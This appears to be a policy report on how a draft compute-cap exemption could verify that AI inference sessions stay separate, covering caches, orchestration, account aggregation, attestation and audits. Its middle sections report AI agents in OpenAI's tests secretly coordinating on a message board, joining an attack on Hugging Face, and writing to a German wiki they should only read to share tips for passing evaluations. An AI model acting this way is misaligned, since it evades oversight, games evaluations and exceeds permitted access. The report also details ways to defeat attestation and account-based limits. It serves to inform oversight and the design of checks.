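The test also measured only the wait for the first token, so it could have missed a neighbour's work slowing later tokens, which might happen when sessions generate text in the same batch. Larger models may also behave differently, since they need more chips per copy and may have fewer customers per copy. A provider that wanted an exemption should therefore repeat the test on every model it serves. This should be affordable, since the whole set of experiments cost about $141.

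### Features that join sessions on purpose

Side channels are a minor link compared with the features that providers sell for carrying information from one session to the next:

- **Saved memory.** OpenAI switched ChatGPT's memory on by default when it introduced the feature in 2024, and Google did the same for its Gemini app in 2025. Users can avoid it for a single conversation. Gemini's Temporary Chat keeps the conversation out of both personalisation and training, and Google deletes it within 72 hours, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Gemini AI Chat Memory, Delete Functions*.
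- **Shared projects and stored files.** These are off until someone creates a project or uploads a file. After that, every session with access can read the same material, and an agent may be able to add to it.
- **Session resumption.** Google's live voice and video service can store a conversation for up to 24 hours so that the user can reconnect. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes this as off by default, and developers must request it in every call. It extends one session and need not join two.
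- **Logs.** OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, as OpenAI's *Your data* explains. These logs don't link sessions unless their contents enter another session or a training run.
- **Training on transcripts.** OpenAI has trained on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Since March 2023, it has excluded API traffic unless the customer opts in.

Under the draft rule, memory and shared files join sessions directly, but training doesn't if the provider meets the rule's conditions for new versions.

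Logs would help a provider prove that its sessions were separate. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of the logs under "zero data retention". Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it removes records that an inspector would need. A regulator could accept records that omit the text, such as which files and tools each session used, or could count such a customer's sessions together.

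### A fault that crossed accounts

A fault elsewhere in a service can expose one customer's data to another even when its features and caches keep customers separate. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), its servers used an open-source library to fetch stored user data over shared connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next user of that connection could receive it. A change OpenAI made that morning caused many more cancellations.

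The first message of some new conversations may also have appeared in another user's history. OpenAI found that the fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

This fault did not involve the model or its KV cache, so a test of the serving software alone would have missed it. An isolation claim needs to cover the whole path from the user's screen to the chips, including the databases that store conversations. The leak was harmless for compute aggregation, though, because the stray titles appeared only on people's screens and did not enter another session's context, where they might have let one session build on another's work. The same fault in a database that supplied saved memories could have let that happen.

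### Which traffic could qualify today

Large services now separate their customers fairly well, but they do not aim to separate one customer's sessions from each other. For ordinary chatbot users, separation between customers is nearly enough for the exemption. Memory links each person's chats, but a few linked chats are far below any proposed limit. A service with ten million such users could plausibly present them as ten million small systems if it tested the boundaries between users and kept records.

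A company that runs a million agents in one account could not qualify for the exemption under the present default settings, because the provider's service by design lets those agents share a cache, read its contents through their usage figures and work from the same files.

Developers who serve many people through one account fall in between. On OpenAI's API, all of a developer's users share a cache unless the developer gives each of them a key. To keep users from sharing a cache on Anthropic's API, the developer would have to leave caching off or put users in separate workspaces, which is practical for a few hundred corporate clients but probably not for millions of individuals. Even without a shared cache, the provider could vouch only for its own servers, because the developer's application may keep its own database and could copy text between users' sessions.

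## Sessions linked outside the provider's servers

Even if a provider closes every channel between sessions on its servers, customers can make thousands of sessions work as one system by feeding the text from some sessions into others. The draft rule's orchestration condition addresses this, but so far the only evidence that a customer meets the condition is the customer's own declaration.

### How an orchestrator joins separate sessions

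An orchestrator usually works in a loop:

1. Someone gives it a goal, such as finding the errors in a large program.
2. It divides the goal into smaller tasks and writes a prompt for each.
3. It sends each prompt to the provider as a new session, which sees nothing but that prompt.
4. Each session does its work and returns text.
5. The orchestrator reads the results, discards the useless ones and writes new prompts that include the useful ones.

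The sessions affect one another only through the last step, which can run on the customer's own computer. The provider's servers receive ordinary prompts and keep a separate KV cache for each, and an auditor would find no leaks between them.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) describes how AI agents jointly proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. Any sensible rule would count this joint effort as one system. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, let the members of each group message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and put that solution in their prompts. Later, its researchers used Codex, the company's coding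 agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

Under the draft rule, all the groups would be counted together, because one organisation set the task and its employees carried ideas from group to group. A regulator who looked only at messages between agents would have counted each group as a separate system.

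The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours, which is 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 for each of 10,000 agents. If the model used as much compute per token as the one in the running example, the agents together ran at about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is eight times Aguirre's 2024 limit but less than a thousandth of the 2025 limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. OpenAI's model may well be larger, but it would have to use more than a thousand times as much compute per token to reach the 2025 limit, so that limit would probably have allowed the run even if the regulator counted all the agents together. The 2024 limit would have allowed it only if the regulator counted the agents separately.

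The agents also needed little communication. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. If the average message was 1,000 tokens long, each agent sent about 27 bits a second. A leak of 1 bit a second would be too slow to carry even one agent's messages, but an ordinary internet connection could carry those of all 10,000 agents.

OpenAI ran both the model and the agents, so it could have counted them itself. A customer could organise a similar effort from outside once a comparable model was on sale. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.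 The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, which many companies and governments could afford.

People can also act as orchestrators by copying text between chats, but they are slow. At Aguirre's figure of seven tokens a second for human text processing, nearly 60,000 people would have had to read around the clock to keep up with OpenAI's agents. Anyone who links sessions on that scale has to read a small sample or let software summarise the text, as OpenAI's researchers did. A regulator can therefore ignore most text copied by hand, except when an organisation's staff move summaries between large groups of agents.

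### Shared repositories and message boards

Agents can cooperate without an orchestrator if they can all read from and write to the same place. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) traces this idea to Gelernter and Carriero, who in 1992 described using a shared data store to connect otherwise independent programs.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes linking sessions deliberately. He had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which started with no memory of the others. The sessions were linked only by a shared code repository. Agents chose their own tasks without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the repository, did the work, uploaded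 the result and deleted the file.

Carlini's agents took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 input tokens for each output token. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents had the same ratio, and the servers processed all the input from scratch, their rate would have been about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is above Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold but only about 1 per cent of the 2025 limit.

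One person ran all of Carlini's agents, so a regulator could find the link by adding up a single customer's sessions. That would not work for EinsteinArena, a public website where agents with different owners work on open mathematical problems. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report that agents on the site had found 11 record results by May 2026. One concerned how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Agents improved one another's solutions until they raised the best known number from 593 to 594, and the site's creators then had agents extend the method, which raised the number to 604. EinsteinArena doesn't ask who owns or runs an agent, so even its operators could not add up the sessions by owner.

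The agents on EinsteinArena pool their work, and the draft rule would link their sessions because it treats text that an agent posts as communication. The provider would have trouble applying the rule, since from its servers an agent reading EinsteinArena looks much like an agent reading any other website. Nobody on EinsteinArena is evading anything, and the site is probably far too small to come near a cap.

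Agents have also created such links despite their developer's attempts to keep them apart. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests began leaving messages for one another in a service meant for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

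One agent also became an orchestrator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the orchestrator. They concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses language that would fit a rule on aggregation when it says the message board let agents "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations".

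This case is the strongest evidence against relying on declarations alone. OpenAI controlled the model, the servers and the tests, and one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board. But the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or how much it mattered. If OpenAI had declared in June that these sessions were separate, the declaration would have been false, though the person who signed it might have believed it.

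A different group of OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German wiki in the same way. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, sharing tips for passing their evaluations. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) quotes the researchers who found the wiki as saying the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Two days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites. A list of forbidden websites would therefore always be out of date.

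### One actor with many accounts, and many people behind one

Adding up sessions by account fails if one customer has thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

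Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that saw the same activity. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Some of the metadata led to individual researchers. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its post doesn't include the records behind its conclusions. But the methods are plausible, and a provider can use them to connect accounts without formally checking each customer's identity. Nobody outside these companies can tell how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

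Distillation is only a partial precedent for breaking a rate cap. The companies collected answers to use as training data, so under Aguirre's definitions the compute counts mainly toward training their new models. The campaigns also used little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, together they would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in the running example, which a system at the 2025 limit would use in half a minute. To reach that limit with 24,000 accounts, a customer would have to run more than 400 sessions at once in every account for as long as the work lasted. That much traffic should be easier to notice than the distillation campaigns were.

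Resellers cause the opposite error. As Sun and Xiao point out, they pool many users behind one account, so a regulator who treated that account as one customer would add together the conversations of unrelated people. A reseller can also have many accounts. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which carried both distillation traffic and other customers' requests. Neither counting each account separately nor adding them all together would have given the right total, because only the reseller knew which requests came from the same customer.

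### Copies that act alike without a message

Shared weights are a harder problem, because two copies of a model in the same situation may make the same choice without exchanging any information. If they do so reliably, a million isolated sessions might behave like one agent, and inspectors could not detect this by examining the connections between sessions.

Experiments confirm that copies of a model are unusually good at matching each other's answers. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 models for open-ended answers, such as the name of any city. When the instructions rewarded matching another player, two copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for two people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20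 models on similar games and found that they often matched or outperformed people. Models coordinated better with others from the same family. Longer reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse.

Copies may also favour one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) notes that AI agents typically betray each other, but reports that telling them how similar they are can lead them to cooperate. In Ballestero and colleagues' games, however, telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference to the outcome.

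Sessions pool computation when something one session worked out reaches another session, or reaches someone who combines their results. Copies that merely act alike do not pool computation. If two copies independently give the same answer, the second has repeated the work of the first. In Aguirre's terms, changing what happened in one session would not change the other's output. The copies agree because they have the same weights, and the compute that produced those weights already counts towards the cap on training.

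Similarity makes copies worse at dividing up work. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for giving different answers, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for people. The copies matched slightly more often than two players choosing at random among four equally likely answers would, while people matched about as often as if they were choosing among 25. Ballestero and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Kim and colleagues, who found that when language models get a question wrong, their errors are highly correlated. A second isolated attempt is therefore less likely to succeed where the first failed than if the attempts were unrelated.

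*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of a model each had to place a job with one of two services. One service had room for six jobs and the other for two. Without communicating, the copies chose the larger service in all 108 decisions, so only six jobs in each group of nine got done. When each copy also received a private random number, some chose the smaller service, and the average number of jobs completed rose to 7.2 out of a possible eight.

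Carlini's agents had the same difficulty even with a shared repository. When they tried to compile the Linux operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Extra agents became useful again only after Carlini changed the tests so that each agent worked on different files. Carlini had to divide the task, and the orchestration condition covers dividing tasks in this way.

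Similarity does help copies start communicating. Tan and colleagues built a simplified version of the German wiki and gave copies of one model the same four-question quiz. The answers were random numbers, and each copy had only two of them in its notes. The prompt forbade sharing answers. The wiki had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's note only by guessing its exact page title.

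Averaged over five models, copies that lacked an answer found one on the wiki and used it 17 per cent of the time in groups of two, 39 per cent in groups of 16 and 56 per cent in groups of 128. Larger groups did better mainly because more copies held each answer, so at least one was more likely to have picked the title that the searching copy tried. Groups that mixed two models had a lower rate than the models' separate results would predict, because the models tended to choose different titles.

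In groups of 128, the rate ranged from 13 to 93 per cent across models. In a separate test of 14 models in groups of 16, the ban reduced sharing in eight. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared answers 55 per cent of the time without the ban and never under it, while two newer Claude models hardly used the wiki with or without the ban. An instruction not to communicate can therefore work well for one model and barely affect another, so a provider would have to test each model it serves.

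In all these games, the copies still passed answers through the wiki. Their similarity only let them know where to look without being told. A regulator therefore doesn't need to treat identical weights as a link between sessions, but should assume that copies can find and use any shared place where they can write, even if nobody arranged it.

Identical choices can still do harm. Ballestero and colleagues quote a warning by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI may lead investors to act alike because they rely on the same model. But a compute cap is a poor remedy for this herding, because small, slow models can also all sell the same shares.

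### Comparing the fixes

A regulator could supplement the customer's declaration in several ways, each of which covers different links:

| Fix | Links it catches | Links it misses | Ordinary customers it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up sessions by account | Agent teams that one customer runs openly | Teams spread over several accounts, owners or providers | App developers and resellers with many users behind one account |
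| Require customers to declare joint tasks | Joint work across accounts, including work that people coordinate by hand | False declarations, and links the customer doesn't know about | Businesses that run many agents |
| Limit the tools agents can use | Shared websites and repositories, including ones that agents find themselves | Text that customers move, and tools on customers' own machines | Programmers and others whose agents need to publish or save work |
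| Check customers' identities | One actor with many accounts | Joint work by different owners, and users hidden behind a reseller | Individuals, students and small firms |

Adding up sessions by account is the easiest of these methods and should be the default, as in the draft rule. It would have caught Carlini's project, as well as both of OpenAI's large groups of agents if a company's internal sessions counted as one account. Resellers and app developers need a way to divide their totals. Sun and Xiao's caching system offers a model, since it isolates each request unless the request names a group with which it shares cached text. For a compute cap, each request could carry a label for the end customer and, where many sessions work together, another for the task. The provider would add up the sessions that shared a label. A reseller that did not supply labels would have to count all its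 users together.

A duty to declare joint tasks could apply only to customers with more than, say, a thousand simultaneous sessions. In the running example, that threshold is a ten-thousandth of the 2025 limit, and hardly any individual would reach it. The duty would make cheating an offence and give companies a reason to find out what their agents are doing, though it would not catch a determined cheat.

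Limits on tools are the only fix in the table that addresses links the customer doesn't know about. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated environments for its agents and restricting their access to the internet. A provider can do the same for the tools it hosts. It has less control when agents work on the customer's own computers, because the model only writes commands and the customer's software carries them out. A general ban on writing to shared places would also disable much of what people use agents for, such as updating code or filling in forms. It would be more reasonable to impose the limits only on customers who run very large numbers of agents and want them counted separately.

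Identity checks are harder for inference than for training. Ansari notes that a company renting chips to train a model is usually a large, identifiable customer with a long-running job, while inference consists of many small requests, many of them sent by software. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does. Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which presumably means more paperwork for some honest students and small companies.

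How many people a provider needs to check depends on the cap. Suppose that accounts without an identity check could each run at most 100 sessions at once. Someone would need 100,000 of these accounts to reach the 2025 limit, about four times as many as Anthropic found in all three campaigns combined, so most people could use a chatbot without showing identification. Under the 2024 limit, ten accounts would be enough, so a provider would have to check almost everyone or allow unchecked accounts only a few sessions each.

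## Isolation guarantees a provider could give

Rules for customers are useful only if the provider's own servers keep sessions apart. A provider could back this up with a written policy, audited separation, separate caches, stateless serving on attested hardware, or separate groups of chips. Each guarantee is generally harder to break and more expensive than the one before it. A provider may need several at once because they cover different links between sessions.

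### A published policy

A provider can promise, in a contract or on its website, that nothing from one customer's sessions will enter another's. This requires no new engineering, and customers can sue if the provider breaks a contract.

AI companies already make similar promises about data retention, such as OpenAI's zero data retention. Even under that promise, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

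Outsiders can't check such a promise, and a provider may break it by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives two examples. A new version of a service may start logging user data, or routing equipment may record thousands of requests while engineers investigate a fault.

The provider can also change its policy. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted to use the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The rule also covered organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes it as overriding earlier agreements, although Anthropic has since made some of these customers eligible to use Fable without retention. Storing transcripts does not link sessions,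 but a provider could withdraw a promise about isolation just as easily. An exemption that rests on a policy should therefore lapse when the policy changes.

### Separation that auditors check

Most cloud services use logical separation, in which customers share machines and software checks which customer's data each request may read. Providers hire auditors to examine such controls, usually under SOC 2 (a standard from the American accounting profession) or ISO 27001 (an international standard). Ansari lists both among Anthropic's certifications.

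For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and its controls, and an accounting firm examines a sample of the evidence. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. The auditor might check that engineers reviewed each change to the code, or that former employees lost their access. ISO 27001 certification covers whether a company has a working process for identifying risks to its information and choosing controls to address them.

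Neither standard includes a test of whether one session can affect another. An auditor could confirm that engineers approved every change to the serving software but miss the fault that Song and colleagues found, in which the software's shared store ignored the isolation setting. The company also decides which products the audit covers. The audit report describes past months, but the software may change every week.

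Large providers already pay for these audits, so a regulator could improve them cheaply. The provider could add a control requiring every release to pass tests for shared caches, load effects and batch effects before it handles customers' requests. Auditors would then check that engineers ran the tests and held back any release that failed.

### Separate caches

A provider can also promise that no session will reuse the KV cache of another customer or, more strictly, of any other request. In Sun and Xiao's tests, giving each account its own cache reduced throughput by about 5 per cent when most repeated text came from the same account.

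If a provider separates requests only by account, a thief with a stolen key could still probe the owner's other requests. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page could do the same, and neither the provider nor the customer would have arranged that link.

Separation by request closes that gap but still covers only the cache. Even Isonomy, a more elaborate design by Sun and Xiao, does not address either differences in the content of replies or text generation on machines that also process prompts. It also assumes that the provider's servers are trustworthy, so it can protect customers from one another but gives a regulator no evidence about what the provider is running.

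### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A provider can supply that evidence by running its service on hardware that signs a statement of which software it has loaded. Apple built Private Cloud Compute this way in 2024, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. A request goes through these steps:

1. The device removes identifying details from the request and attaches a single-use credential, which proves that the request is valid but not who sent it. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides its network address.
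2. Apple's load balancer suggests a small set of servers that are likely to be free. It can't read the request.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and its signed statement of the software it is running. If the software does not match an entry in a public log, the device refuses to send the request there. Otherwise, it encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it.
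4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the user's data.

The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more while they are running. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its staff have no ordinary way to inspect the servers' contents. Whenever a server restarts, its security chip generates a new random encryption key for the storage, which makes any data left there unreadable. The software also periodically recycles the memory that held users' data, in case a deletion failed.

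Apple can add entries to the public log but cannot remove one without detection. It promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can then look for faults, though a faulty version might handle requests for weeks before they see it.

A stateless server keeps nothing between requests, so it must process the whole conversation again at every turn, which can add a lot of computation in long conversations. With 1,000 new tokens per turn, ten turns require processing 55,000 tokens instead of 10,000. The draft exemption doesn't require statelessness, because it allows a server to keep a session's KV cache for that same session.

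The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in its review *PCC* (2024) that Apple's promise to retain nothing can hold for inference but probably not for training, since a model trained on users' data retains something of it. An exemption would therefore still need the draft's separate condition on new versions of the model.

### Later systems

In 2026 Apple began extending the design to Google's data centres, where the system runs on NVIDIA's AI chips and Intel's processors. Apple controls neither the buildings nor the hardware there. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additional protections. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the signed statements must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's product is not enough to fake them.

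Apple also restarts "shared inference software" after a short time. This suggests different users' requests pass through the same running program, so a fault in that program could link their sessions until the next restart. The design mainly aims to keep users' data from the companies that run the servers, which is a different goal from keeping sessions apart.

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both from 2025, follow a similar pattern. Meta uses AMD processors with NVIDIA chips, while Google uses its own AI chips, called TPUs. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system and found a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' addresses. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users adds noise. As with the covert channels in Millen's analysis, that protection weakens when there is little other traffic.

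Users of any such system still have to trust some outside parties. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* names the hardware manufacturer, the network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

### How attestation works on AI chips

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for it. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. A customer's computer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints, which prevents the operator from replaying an old signature. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts.

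An AI server needs attestation from two chips. The main processor's statement covers the operating system and serving software. The AI chip's statement covers its built-in software and whether its protected mode is on. Google Cloud rents out machines that support both and encrypt data moving between the two chips.

This adds little delay. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a chat system that checks for a genuine H100 in protected mode before it sends a prompt, and found the delay negligible with a model of about 32 billion parameters. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open system modelled on Apple's, added less than 10% to the time of each pass through the AI chip. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would require less trust in the hardware, but *OpenPcc* cites a system of that kind that generates 0.2 tokens a second, 1/250 of the speed of the session in the running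 example.

A provider that uses several kinds of chip would need attestation on each. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Support for attestation varies between these chips.

### What AI companies offer now

In September 2026 Ansari rated attested inference "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration. Google and Amazon sold protected machines but did not offer attestation through their main AI services. As of 22 May, Anthropic and OpenAI had not documented any attested inference.

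That is no longer true of OpenAI, which announced on 25 November that it was testing Private Inference with a few customers. The product is in alpha and has no published price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the product processes data in attested environments and has no date for general release.

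Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, published with the security company Pattern Labs, sketches a reference design for how such a service could work. The data-protection product Anthropic announced in September instead stores records in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, which limits who can read them but does not attest the software that runs the model. Ansari's rating still seems right, since OpenAI's test is small and Anthropic's design is not a product.

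### Physical attacks

Someone who can open a server may be able to fake its attestation. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and the rest of the machine:

- Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 to defeat the memory encryption of Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.
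- WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel server, also with DDR4.
- TEE.fail extracted keys from servers with DDR5, the current type, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which depends on the main processor's protection.

WireTap and TEE.fail work because these processors encrypt a given value at a given memory address the same way every time. An attacker who records the encrypted traffic can see when values repeat and use the pattern to work out a key. With that key, the operator of an unprotected machine can sign a statement that the machine is running approved software.

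Intel and AMD do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. Many business customers can accept that, because they mainly want protection from hackers and curious employees. But a compute regulator is checking the company that owns the building, and that company has unlimited time alone with the machines and could easily afford the equipment.

Attestation therefore needs physical safeguards too. Apple photographs its servers' components at high resolution, seals each server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers reach the data centre. A regulator could require similar steps and keep its own register of approved machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that regulators should aim to detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. The risk of detection would probably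 deter a company that fears losing its licence, but it may not deter a government. Ansari's later paper found no inference mechanism adequate against a state-level operator.

### Attested software can still be faulty

A genuine attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't show whether that software isolates sessions. If the approved software lets one session read another's cache, the hardware will still correctly report that the approved software is running.

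Two breaches in November 2026 show how attested services can fail. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that the provider Phala had left a server in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the hardware protection was not in use. At NEAR AI, another provider, the protection worked, but attackers exploited flaws in the serving software and NEAR's own code to run their own code inside the protected machine.

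An outside software company, teemoon, had nearly caught the NEAR AI problem. It had examined dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July and noticed that some controls had no password, but it missed the two flaws that let attackers exploit this. Separately, four volunteer reviews missed a flaw in the reseller Venice's encryption. Miller, who wrote one of the four, found only one professional audit of the software underlying these services. Publishing code is therefore not enough, and an exemption should require the provider to pay for expert reviews of every major release.

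Attestation can still connect laboratory results to a live service. If the signed statement covers the serving software's version, settings and connector to any shared store, a regulator can test an identical copy in a laboratory and know that the provider is running the version that passed. Phala's case shows why the statement must include the settings.

### How far formal verification has gone

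A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of faults that testing can miss. The best-known system with such a proof is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. It can act as a separation kernel, dividing a computer into compartments that communicate only through approved channels. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code meet its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. In 2013, Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for seL4, meaning that, with suitable settings, one compartment cannot affect what is visible to another except through an approved channel.

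The 2013 proof covers a single processor core and excludes timing channels, which are the main way information leaks between sessions on AI services. It also holds only if the hardware behaves as modeled.

The larger obstacle is batching. A separation kernel keeps programs apart, but a batched service handles hundreds of sessions inside one program. To rely on the kernel's proof, a provider would have to run a separate copy of the program for each session and lose the savings from batching. Otherwise, someone would have to verify both the software that controls the AI chips and the serving program itself, which is far larger than seL4 and changes every few weeks.

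A verified kernel could be useful sooner in the software around the model, separating the tools and files that different agents use. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) lists kernel-level session isolation among the defences for software that connects models to tools. A provider could try to prove narrower properties of the serving program, such as that every cache label includes the customer's identity.

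### Separate groups of chips

The most expensive guarantee is for the provider to divide its chips into groups with no cables between them and keep each session in one group. A regulator could then count each group as one system, as under the cluster rule.

In the running example, a thousand H100s at full speed serve 100,000 sessions and run at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A service with ten million sessions would need a hundred such groups, each at one per cent of Aguirre's 2025 limit. The 2024 limit would allow only ten chips per group, which is too few to run some large models.

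Small groups waste more capacity because a busy group can't pass work to an idle one. If sessions arrive at random, the number in a group typically varies by about the square root of its average. A group averaging 100,000 sessions would vary by about 316, so 1 per cent of spare capacity would cover three times the typical variation. A group averaging 1,000 would need nearly 10 per cent for the same margin. Each group also needs its own copy of every model it offers.

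Model Vault, from the Canadian company Cohere, has some of these features. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), it serves one customer per system and uses attested hardware. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. Serving one customer per system suits aggregation by customer, since the system's total compute is also the customer's total.

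Physical separation can fail if the groups share storage for memories and files, or a management network that can reach all of them. Someone could also connect a cable after the inspectors leave. Every group needs an outside connection to receive prompts, and agents in different groups could use these connections to exchange text. The guarantee therefore depends on limiting what each group can send out.

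### Which conditions each guarantee could support

The table matches the guarantees to the four conditions of the draft exemption that concern links between sessions.

| Guarantee | State | Memory | Communication | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Promise only | Promise only | Promise only | No |
| Audited separation | Partly | Yes, for the databases and files in the audit | Only if the audit includes tests for side channels | No |
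| Separate caches | Yes, for the KV cache | No | Only for signals through the cache | No |
| Stateless serving on attested hardware | Yes, if experts have reviewed the code | Yes, on the provider's servers | Partly, since timing and batch effects may remain | No |
| Separate groups of chips | Yes, between groups | Yes, if groups share no storage | Yes, if the provider limits outgoing traffic | No |

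For an ordinary chatbot, audited separation, added tests and separate caches for each customer would probably be enough, because the provider has little to gain by secretly linking strangers' requests. A company that wants to count large numbers of its own agents separately has a strong motive to cheat, so it should have to provide attestation and physical separation as well.

None of the guarantees covers orchestration, and Apple's design makes that condition harder to check because it hides who sent each request, which prevents Apple from adding up one person's sessions. But a provider could limit the number of single-use credentials it gives each customer. Suppose each credential expires after ten minutes and allows at most 30,000 tokens, which is what one session in the running example writes in that time. A customer who received 1,000 credentials every ten minutes could not average more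 than about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the provider would not need to know which requests were theirs.

Automated monitoring could help detect customers who spread a task over several accounts. OpenAI is testing a safety system that looks for patterns across related sessions and reports only the type of problem it finds, without showing the text to staff. A similar system could look for sessions working on the same task and report how many there are. It would have to send that number only to the provider or regulator, because feeding it back into the sessions would create another link between them.

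## How a regulator could check isolation

A provider that wants the exemption has a reason to overstate how well it separates its sessions, so a regulator would need its own evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible sources of evidence into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer could expose a violation on its own, so that a flaw in one layer would not keep the violation hidden.

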